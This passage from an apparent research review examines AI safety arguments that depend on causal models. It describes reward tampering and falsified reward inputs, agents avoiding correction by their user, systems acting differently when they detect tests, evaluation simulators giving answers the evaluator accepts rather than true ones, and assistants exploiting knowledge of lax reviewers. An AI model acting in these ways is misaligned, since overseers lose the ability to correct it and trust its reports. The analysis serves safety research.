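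To do this, somebody must know every path by which the action could affect the reward through the protected variable. Suppose that in the designers' model a camera reading determines whether the short way is open, but they have forgotten the arrow from the person's position to the reading. They hold the position fixed in the calculation, but the reading still changes to "clear" after the robot barges, and barging earns 10 again. This can happen even if the robot misunderstands nothing, because the missing arrow in the designers' graph makes the training reward wrong.

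Experiments cannot fully make up for missing knowledge here because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they do not identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Suppose a recommendation system is allowed to build users' loyalty but should not gain by changing their preferences. An article can affect loyalty, which can later affect both the reward and the preferences. The calculation must treat the user's loyalty as changed when working out the reward and as unchanged when working out the preferences, and no real user can be in both conditions. Designers can compute such a case in a simulator, or make further assumptions about how the two conditions are related, but the result then depends on those assumptions.

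They must also choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user: freezing preferences at their starting values, letting them drift by a simple rule, and simulating what would have happened under random recommendations. Each slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed their preferences somewhat.

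Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that one example is enough to demonstrate instability, but that proving stability is an open problem. Stability is a further claim about effects, and the designers again have to establish it.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

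A system needs a concept of harm to avoid it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The paper compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

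| | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Die but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 50% | 80% | 10% |

Maximising survival does not favour either treatment. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm (the last column), so any λ above zero favours treatment 1. In general, the harm of an outcome is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero.

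A randomised trial cannot supply the last column, as in Nayebi's example of a treatment that may cure some patients and harm others. The survival rates for treatment 2 are consistent with any amount of harm from zero to 20%. The harm is zero if everyone who died under treatment would have died anyway, and 20% if all of them would have lived without it. A system that assumed the wrong mechanism could therefore assign treatment 2 zero harm.

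Richens and colleagues assume that the full causal model is known, and discuss using upper bounds on harm when it is not. In this example the bound is 20% for both treatments, so with λ = 2 a system that used it would score both at 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and no treatment at 0.5. It would withhold even treatment 1, which harms nobody and saves 30% of patients. To do better, somebody has to know how the treatments work, for instance from evidence that patients died of the drug.

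Richens and colleagues also apply their measure of harm to a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on trial data. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The harm figure depends on an assumption about which parts of a patient's response stay fixed when the dose changes, and trials that give each patient a single dose cannot test that assumption.

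They prove that developers cannot simply leave out these counterfactuals. A "factual" objective scores only the situation, the action and its outcome. Under mild conditions, for every such objective there is some change in the environment after which it favours a needlessly harmful policy, even if developers retrain the system there. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would serve the person at least as well on average and cause less harm. The argument is strong for someone who accepts the definition of harm. But a hospital that cares only about how many patients survive has no reason to prefer treatment 1, and the theorem does not show that more of its patients would die. It also doesn't establish how likely the change in the environment is.

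Designers have to choose the default action, and the choice changes what counts as harm. Withholding treatment harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms 30% of patients if the default is treatment 1. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition that adds a default level of utility to the causal model. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition is too hard to compute except in simple models. Both definitions need a causal model, and the result depends on whose model is used. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's expected harm using the agent's own internal model, so an agent can cause a great deal of harm even when its expected harm is zero.

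### Proofs about a world model

Some researchers want stronger assurance than training can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts: a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

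Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model includes birds eating grain but not the insects that damage it, a verifier could validly prove that shooting birds will not reduce the harvest, even though it might. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model that includes all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of what could happen. The model can leave out everything else. A model for a braking system can ignore the colour of the car, for example, but someone has to know that colour doesn't affect braking and ice does.

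Overestimating the range of possible outcomes is a sound way to handle uncertainty between causal models, as long as the true model is among those considered. Without experiments or causal assumptions, however, the range can be so wide that a verifier approves little besides what people already do. In the hospital from the previous section, half of the patients got a treatment and half of each group recovered. Its records alone allow a recovery rate from 25% to 75% if it treats everyone, and the same if it treats no one. If the specification requires at least 40%, neither policy passes. Only the doctors' existing practice does, at 50%, provided that nothing else changes. A trial that found 75% recovery under treatment would let treating everyone pass too.

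A planner can also consider several possible shifts and learn which one occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, model a planner that sees only part of its surroundings and does not know what has changed, such as a delivery rover in an unfamiliar climate. The planner assigns probabilities to combinations of the current state and a possible shift, and updates them after each observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. However, the planner starts with a correct causal model, and the actual shift must be among those it considers.

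Even then, the planner may not be able to identify the shift. In their example, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The planner cannot tell these apart by watching the coin, and it doesn't need to if it is only betting on the next toss. But if somebody swapped the coin for one with two heads, the result would be heads every time in the first case and only half the time in the second.

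In complicated environments, people cannot write the world model by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn models a verifier can analyse, and cites work on learning models whose error can be measured. For a safety argument, the error must be small for the actions the system will take, including those it did not take while learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

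### A predictor without goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to learn a causal model without being an agent. Its world model assigns probabilities to causal theories that might explain the observations. A separate part uses those theories to answer questions and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

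Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal safety argument for such a predictor. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens when people use it, so nothing in training favours predictions that steer the world. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely each output is to cause a specified harm, and blocks outputs that raise the odds too much. To cause a harm that takes many steps, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

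P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them.

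The guardrail needs the probability of harm under an intervention. The predictor must also treat its own published forecasts as interventions, which may change the future but are not evidence about the past. This prevents the self-delusion of the imitator with the two boxes and lets the predictor account for forecasts that make themselves true or false.

The guardrail handles uncertainty between causal models by taking a weighted average of the risk under each one. Suppose an action has a 1% risk of serious harm under one model and a 40% risk under another, while doing nothing has a 1% risk under both. The guardrail blocks any action that more than doubles the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the second model has a weight of 10%, the average risk is 4.9%. This makes the odds of harm about five times as high as with doing nothing, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the second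 model has a weight of 1%, the average risk is 1.4% and the guardrail allows the action.

If two causal models fit the data equally well, their relative weight stays the same as in the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours models with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, a model that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. In the example, the guardrail would then allow the action even if the longer model were true. A large body of scientific data includes many experiments, but it may include none on the action in question.

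Bengio and colleagues state three conditions that their case for accuracy requires. At least one causal model that the predictor can express must be correct. As the data grow, they must eventually reveal everything about the causal model that observable facts could reveal. Every mechanism that governs a future event must already have governed some past one. This last condition is easy to accept for the laws of physics but more doubtful for the coarser regularities that a usable forecast relies on, such as how markets or governments respond to a new kind of machine.

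The safety theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's probabilities, given the data and the prior, not by what would actually happen. Bengio and colleagues leave out of scope honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and say their theorems do not settle whether the ideal predictor would recognise the relevant hazards. Their argument is therefore mainly against hidden goals. If the assumptions hold, a hospital using such a predictor could rule out deliberate deception, but it would still have to ask whether the data include the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

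### Whose knowledge counts

The proposals divide the causal knowledge between system and designers in different ways:

| Proposal | What the system must get right | What the designers must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to an off switch | How far the person's command depends on the value of the plan | The model of what people value, and any hard-coded override |
| Penalty on side effects | What its plans may change, or where it does not know | What counts as a side effect |
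| Path-specific objective | Only how to do its task | The paths through the protected variable, its default course and its stability |
| Counterfactual harm | What would have happened to the same person otherwise, unless designers supply the model | The default action |
| Proof about a world model | Nothing, if it can only act within the proof | The range of all relevant effects |
| Predictor with a guardrail | The probability of harm under each intervention | The data, the prior and the definition of harm |

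Tests of a system's causal knowledge are relevant only to the middle column. A system that passed every such test could still knock people into the river because its designers had left an arrow out of their graph. But other people can inspect a graph that designers have written down, argue about it and run experiments on parts of it before anyone uses the system, which is harder to do with beliefs stored in a network's weights.

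As a system becomes more capable and learns more about the world, it may estimate the effects of its plans better, which strengthens safety arguments that rely on its own knowledge. But it will also find actions that its designers never considered, and a causal graph drawn for the old actions may have no arrows for the new ones.

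## Safety arguments that need the system not to detect causes

As a system learns more about the world, it can learn how people judge, reward and stop it. Some safety arguments hold only if it doesn't learn this, or doesn't act on it. Several arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous depend on the opposite assumption, that a capable system will work out where its rewards come from and use that knowledge.

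### A path from action to reward

A reinforcement learner gets its reward from a physical process, such as a program that scores sensor readings, and it may be able to change that process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. They analyse it with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

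An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and if this would raise its reward. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path shows only that the goal is possible, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area. The reward it observes is

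R = θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area),

where θ₁ and θ₂ can each be +1 or −1. Two tiles in the grid hold these parameters, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. At the start they wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds, but a human user corrects them if the agent passes by.

In the diagram, one path from the agent's action to the reward runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and another runs through the parameters. On a grid with one rock and one diamond, an agent that leaves the parameter-changing tiles alone can earn at most 1 per step. If it sets both parameters to +1 and delivers both objects, it earns 2, so a standard optimal agent tampers with the parameters.

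This prediction assumes that the agent knows about the path. The diagram describes what would actually raise the reward, and Everitt and colleagues say that the resulting goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to pursue them. If an agent plans with its own model of the grid, and that model has no arrow from the tiles to the reward, the agent does not expect stepping on a tile to affect the reward, so it has no reason to go there.

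A system can be unsafe even if it doesn't know how its reward is computed, because trial and error can take the place of that knowledge. If an agent steps on a tile by accident and then gets more reward, ordinary training will make it step there more often. Everitt and colleagues mention experiments in which rats, without needing to know what an electrode was, pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

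### Knowing about a path and planning with it

Designers can also let the agent know about the path but leave it out of the agent's planning. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, express the difference through two interventions. Let πₜ be the agent's policy at time t. The agent can judge a policy π by what would follow from

do(πₜ = π),

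which includes any later changes that its actions or other people make to the policy, or by what would follow from

do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = πₜ₊₂ = … = π),

which treats the policy as permanent. An agent that plans in the permanent way ignores the possibility that somebody will change it, however much it knows about that possibility.

The 2019 paper applies this idea to agents that judge the future by the reward function they have now:

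| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward it will observe | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Foresees changes | By its present parameters, expecting its later choices to follow later ones | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Ignores changes | By its present parameters, as if they would stay the same | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles to change them, and gathers diamonds as intended |

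The agent that foresees changes avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks later. The agent that ignores changes gains nothing by avoiding the user. This doesn't depend on the agent being ignorant, so Everitt and colleagues can claim that the design gives it no incentive to avoid the user, however capable it becomes.

Their claim holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world. If other people can read the reward function's parameters, for example, an agent might gain by changing them to convince those people that it will cooperate. The design also has a drawback, since an agent that ignores changes to its reward function won't protect it from accidents. And an agent may still change something it has no incentive to change. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*,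 therefore separates the incentive to control a variable from the tendency to influence it, which includes side effects.

The choice of learning algorithm may determine which of these agents a developer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an on-policy method, naturally take later changes into account, while Q-learning, an off-policy method, may ignore them. The on-policy learning that removes imitators' self-delusions may therefore also teach a system that correction reduces its reward.

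In another design, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible. Its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, although Everitt and colleagues warn that this could extend to interrogating the user by force. The designers also have to specify how feedback depends on the user's wishes, and the agent cannot use its data to check whether they got this right. If they leave out ways the agent could corrupt the feedback, the agent may draw wrong conclusions about those wishes from feedback it has corrupted.

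An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own camera can still correctly believe that there is no diamond there. This remedy replaces the ceiling premise with a floor premise that the agent's beliefs track the task accurately. The reward function also has to interpret those beliefs correctly.

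### Testing what the reward refers to

In the cases so far, the agent either knew about the path or didn't. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would look for it. If people use rewards to tell an agent that something about the world is good, the agent has to infer what that something is, and it may infer that it is the sending of the reward itself. They argue that no observation can refute this inference.

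The Decoder published an explanation for general readers in which the agent watches a number through a camera. Suppose the number measures how well things are going in the world. The world hypothesis is that the agent's reward depends on the state of the world, and the camera hypothesis is that it depends on whatever number reaches the camera. Both fit every reward the agent has received. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the world hypothesis is wrong.

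Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Say that useful work earns 0.6 per step on either hypothesis, and that holding up the card earns 1 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the camera hypothesis and N the number of steps it cares about. If the test succeeds, the agent gains 0.4 on every step. If it fails, the agent loses 0.6 once and goes back to work. Testing pays when

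0.4 × N × p > 0.6 × (1 − p).

With p at 1%, this holds once N reaches 149. An agent that cares only about the next ten steps would need p above 13%. Even a small suspicion therefore leads a patient agent to run the test, much as it led the hospital's system to treat its patients. Willingness to act on an unlikely hypothesis prevents causal mistakes, but it can also lead an agent to its reward channel.

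According to The Decoder, the agent would then never stop trying to make it more certain that the camera sees a 1. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all available energy.

Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists the six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses how each might fail:

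| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human | It earns reward without asking where reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | Its design makes it pessimistic, or keeps it close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | It has only ever dealt with a closed world, such as a chessboard |
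| Testing the hypotheses costs it little | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| It can probably do whatever nobody can show to be impossible, if it has enough possible actions | Its developers physically contain it together with its operator |
| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

A safety argument could rest on any of these failures, but some make an agent less useful, such as planning only a few steps ahead or no longer learning. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept this without a good reason. In Cohen's own judgement, which he describes as deliberately optimistic, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving such systems. Of this, 48 percentage points come from people preventing others from deploying dangerous agents, and only 10 from at least one assumption failing in every such agent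 that careless developers build.

Some critics reject the idea that a system trained on reward must be trying to obtain it. They point out that people do not generally set out to maximise dopamine, the brain's reward signal. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide to a system that learns only from reward, because people also have innate drives. He adds that some tasks require a system to seek reward. For example, a system that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games, and plays each one fifty times, has to find out what produces reward and then do it.

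The video game example shows that a very general system needs to be able to investigate the source of its rewards, but not that it will question rewards in familiar work, where it already has an adequate account of them. Cohen thinks it would, because a strategy that works in new games would at least be worth considering elsewhere. He also argues that a system that dismisses the camera hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, and so be less competent. That is plausible if the bias is general, but training might produce a narrow one.

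Cohen agrees with Everitt and colleagues that what an agent leaves out of its model matters. He calls tampering with the reward function a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model, because such an agent can be given its reward function and won't try to change it if its model leaves out the possibility that its actions could do so. He considers input tampering the real problem and rejects the remedy based on beliefs, because he thinks it requires a perfect world model that nobody can write. Everitt and colleagues require only that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done and that the reward function can read the agent's beliefs.

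### Changing one's own future data

A system can also gain by influencing the data it will receive later. The articles a recommendation system shows today affect what its users want to read tomorrow. If designers train the system only on the next click, they may expect it to ignore this effect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested that expectation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a simple game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a learner at one step and the same learner at the next. One action gives more reward now but lowers the reward at the next step, and the other does the reverse. A learner that optimizes only the current step's reward should always choose the first action.

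Some learners failed the test. When the researchers added an outer training loop, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the worst performers with copies of better ones, learners sometimes came to give up immediate reward for later reward. Q-learning sometimes failed the test too. In a simulated recommendation task, learners with a strong outer loop improved their scores by changing the users they served. The learners passed the test when the researchers moved them between copies of the environment, so that no learner inherited the consequences of its own actions.

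This can happen without any foresight. Suppose the greedy action adds 1 to the current step's reward and subtracts 2 from the next step's, while the other action changes neither. A learner that is always greedy averages about −1 per step, and one that is never greedy averages 0. A loop that compares total scores will keep the second learner, although neither looks ahead. Selection then exploits the causal path from an action to the next step's reward, which neither learner needs to represent.

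These experiments were small, predate today's language models, and don't show how often the effect occurs in practice. But they refute the general claim that a system trained for immediate results cannot come to influence its own future inputs. A developer who makes this claim about a particular system must consider every process that selects among its versions, including the company's own decisions about which version to keep.

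### Answers the evaluator would accept

People could do without many ceiling premises if a system told them what it knew. They might try to train it to do so by rewarding correct answers, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may fail. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including its beliefs about latent variables, which its developers cannot observe.

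Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

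However, the developers can reward only what an evaluator believes to be true. In one of the paper's examples, a system predicts whether pieces of code are correct and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The system could learn to be honest, or it could become an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer that the engineer would give. With 1,000 pieces of code and one point for each answer that the engineer accepts, the scores might be:

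| | Honest system that knows the truth | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer is always right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The engineer is predictably wrong about 20 pieces | 980 | 1,000 |

If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, training favours the simulator. If the engineer makes none, the two systems score equally. They then differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the honest system reports the flaws and the simulator calls the code correct.

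The impossibility theorem generalises the case of the perfect engineer. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err under some other conditions, and the training method does not favour some systems over others when all are robustly capable in training, then the method may produce an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method is certain to produce an honest system. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and others.

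The paper defines an agent as robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution shift. Trained systems don't meet this standard. Friedl and colleagues also use two weaker versions. One requires optimal policies only under the training conditions, and the other allows some regret but still covers a wide range of shifts.

When the engineer makes predictable mistakes, a strictly optimal system has to be dishonest, because it must match the engineer on all 1,000 pieces. If systems may fall up to 2% short of the best score in training, an honest system also qualifies. But if regret must stay that low under every shift, including one that makes the misjudged pieces common, the honest system loses too much score to qualify.

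When the engineer is perfect in training, a weaker definition doesn't help, because the simulator gets the highest possible training score and so meets any looser standard too.

A less capable system may also share the engineer's mistakes. If it believes the flawed code is correct, it is honest when it says so. Its developers still get a wrong answer, and no method of eliciting its beliefs would reveal the flaw, because the system does not know about it.

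The premise that training favours no capable system over another is easier to dispute. Real training methods may favour honesty, or the reverse, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely either is. It also covers only methods that depend on the system's behaviour, so feedback based on the system's inner workings might avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues list such methods as future work. They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

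The paper shows more generally that if two goals lead to the same best behaviour throughout training, a method that accepts any capable system may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This bears on the dispute about reward. If a system never had an opportunity to tamper during training, it would have earned the same rewards whether it cared about the world or about the camera, so its training record would support neither Cohen's prediction nor that of his critics.

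### Behaving the same in a test and in use

Developers who test a system before release assume it will behave in use as it did in the tests. This assumption is reasonable if the system cannot tell testing from use, or if it can but does not act on the difference.

Suppose a system takes a harmful shortcut in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests and all real use, the shortcut will appear in 1% of tests and 10% of real use. Running more tests only makes the estimate of 1% more precise.

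Test results are misleading whenever a system's behaviour depends on whether it thinks the situation is real, even if the system isn't hiding anything. They can make it look safer or less safe than it is. For example, a medical assistant that realises a test patient is invented might skip a tedious check because nobody can come to harm. Its developers would then underestimate how careful it is with real patients.

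The assumption that systems cannot detect tests has become harder to defend. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones well above chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the ability to tell tests from real use is more common than it was a year earlier. For leading models, a developer now has to argue that the system doesn't act on the difference, which is a claim about its aims and habits.

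### Whether a system can have one ability without the other

A developer may need a system to understand people well enough to follow their intentions, but not well enough to understand how they oversee it. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents and causal models gives some reason to doubt that a system can meet both requirements.

Suppose a coding assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever a reviewer approves its work. Careful work always passes but carries an effort penalty of 0.2. Careless work has no penalty and passes unless the reviewer inspects it, which happens with probability q. The expected reward is 0.8 for careful work and 1 − q for careless work, so the best policy is to be careful whenever q is above 0.2. Suppose also that several reviewers take turns, and some inspect often while others rarely do. If the assistant is told only who is on duty and still chooses well,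 it must have learned something about how each reviewer works.

The theorem shows that this holds generally. If a system's rewards depend on its overseers, a developer cannot claim both that the system handles every relevant shift and that it has learned nothing about its oversight.

This inference can fail in several ways. The assistant might be rewarded for software that works, whether or not anyone reviews it. If careful work were then best at every inspection rate, nothing could be learned about the reviewers from its choices. Developers can rarely arrange this, because they usually can't observe whether the software works in every case and have to rely on somebody's judgement. The assistant might also have always had the same reviewer, who inspected at the same rate, in which case it could have done well with a single fixed habit.

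A more serious gap is that the theorem excludes tasks in which the system's actions change the variables that affect its reward. It covers an assistant that predicts whether a reviewer will inspect its work, but not one that could distract the reviewer. Tampering with oversight always involves changing such variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to these tasks in 2025, but Friedl and colleagues describe the extension as partial. The related theorem about agents with many goals covers these tasks but excludes irreversible changes, and an assistant that has lost its overseer's trust may be unable to regain it.

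Even where a theorem applies, it shows only what a system must know, not how the system will use that knowledge. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem about robust agents takes the agent's utility as given. For example, a system that understands its reviewers could use that understanding to write code that is easier for them to check.

For some proposals, the conflict is apparent without a theorem. A robot that defers to an off switch for good reasons has to know how much a person's command depends on the value of the robot's plan. The plan's value affects the command through what the person notices. If the robot knows that the person stops a bad plan only when its drawbacks are visible, it can infer that hiding them would keep the plan going. The floor premise and the ceiling premise concern the same part of the causal graph, so a developer cannot assume both.

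The premises are easier to combine when they concern different parts of the world. A chess program can be excellent at chess and have no model of the computer it runs on, and Cohen expects such a system to be strongly biased towards the chessboard. This separation is harder to keep the more a system's work involves people. Its developer can then replace the premise that the system's knowledge is limited with a premise about how it plans, as in the design that ignores changes to its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. Until somebody has done that for a given system, the claim that it leaves a path out of its plans needs evidence, just as the claim that it doesn't know the path exists does.

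## Testing whether a system has the causal knowledge that is assumed

A safety argument may assume that a system can foresee certain effects, or that it cannot work out certain causes. A developer can check such an assumption by asking the system questions, letting it run experiments, drawing conclusions from its past choices, or certifying only the knowledge that one task needs.

### Questions about causes

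CLadder, a test from 2023, asked language models questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. The best models now come close to people on the easiest causal questions. In *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro picked out the causal relations in a text with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for people. This task mostly tests reading, since the text already expresses the relation, and a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well (87%) as one with 32 billion. The models did worse on the harder levels, interventions and counterfactuals, where people still scored 92.8% and 91.0%. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models do worse on counterfactuals because they have to notice that the question changes the situation and then reason within the changed one, but their training data record only what actually happened.

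A correct answer may also come from memory, in which case it doesn't show that the model could find a cause nobody has written about. *Caliper* (2026) examines how far models rely on verbal cues rather than causal structure in CLadder and two other public tests. It presents its findings as a weakness of the usual way of testing, in which models get no worked examples or further training, rather than as an upper limit on what the models can do.

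*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on invented systems of 10 to 30 variables. A hidden causal model generates all the data, so the researchers can compute the right answer to every question. A model has four turns in which it can request observations or experiments. It then lists the causes or effects of a variable or makes a decision, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. The researchers also had the models answer without data, to find out how much they could guess from the wording.

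| Correct answers | No data | Reasons about data | Also writes code | Works in separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 64% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-4o (an older model) | 40% | 44% | 33% | 39% |

Comparisons with the first column are rough because it comes from a larger set of tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 clearly learned something from the data. GPT-6 Astra did no better than guessing in one set-up and much better in another, so a single score can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. On simpler questions that specify which comparison to make, nine of the 17 models reached at least 96% in at least one set-up.

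### From answers to actions

A correct answer shows that a system can answer the question when asked. To use the same knowledge during a task, the system also has to realise that the question matters and work out what to test.

In the other half of *ACED*, twelve models had to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. Each system has about 25 controls, and the model can run 15 experiments before recommending a fix. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal role of each control at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal which control matters. A fix works if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. The model must also give a mostly correct account of the cause for the repair to be accepted.

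Over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra averaged 43% accepted repairs, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models on the questions, stayed below 4%. The researchers recorded how far each investigation got, here in the first run:

| Share of systems in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 59% | 57% |
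| also tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 44% | 54% |
| ran a working fix | 50% | 39% | 6% |
| recommended a working fix | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| also explained the cause | 41% | 17% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often found a relevant control but rarely the right dose or combination. The researchers say that the record shows where an investigation stopped, but not whether the problem was in causal reasoning, statistics or search.

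GPT-6 Astra's average was 53%, but its results varied widely between kinds of problem. It fixed 83% of the systems whose hidden cause it could reach through a single setting, but only 6% of those with two independent causes and 6% of those in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. A hospital worried about a drug that harms some of its patients would therefore learn little from the average.

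A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested the top ones did nearly as well, fixing 51% of the systems. The script had an easier task, because it kept all its data in memory and could request controls by their identifiers, while the agents had to rely on their own notes. But its success shows that correlations can be a good guide to what to test, even in systems designed so that acting on untested correlations leads to bad results.

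### Right predictions from a wrong model

An agent can also predict well without having found the causal structure. In *CausaLab*, agents study one crystal and then predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same laws. Each episode has a new, randomly generated causal model. The researchers compare the agent's causal graph with the true one and give it a score from 0 to 1, which falls if the agent misses arrows or invents them. In systems with six variables, the results for GPT-5.2-high were:

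| | Correct predictions | Score for the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent can see the second crystal's other properties, so a formula that links them to the frequency is enough for a correct prediction. The formula can be right even if the agent is wrong about how the properties affect one another. In that case, if heating the crystal also changed its conductivity, the formula would mislead anyone who wanted to raise the frequency by heating it. A developer who needs a floor premise about interventions should therefore test predictions about interventions.

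Many agents also stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and the failed runs usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one step in which GPT-5-mini checked its hypothesis against its data raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared language models with a classical algorithm on a similar task. On a score for correctly directed arrows, the algorithm reached 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. Graphs drawn at random scored 23.6%, which is one reason Deb and colleagues present the results as a calibration of their test rather than a verdict on the models. The algorithm tended to leave out true arrows, and the language models tended to add false ones. These errors have different consequences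 for a safety argument, since a system that misses an arrow may overlook a side effect, while one that adds an arrow may avoid a harmless action.

### When a causal model helps an agent

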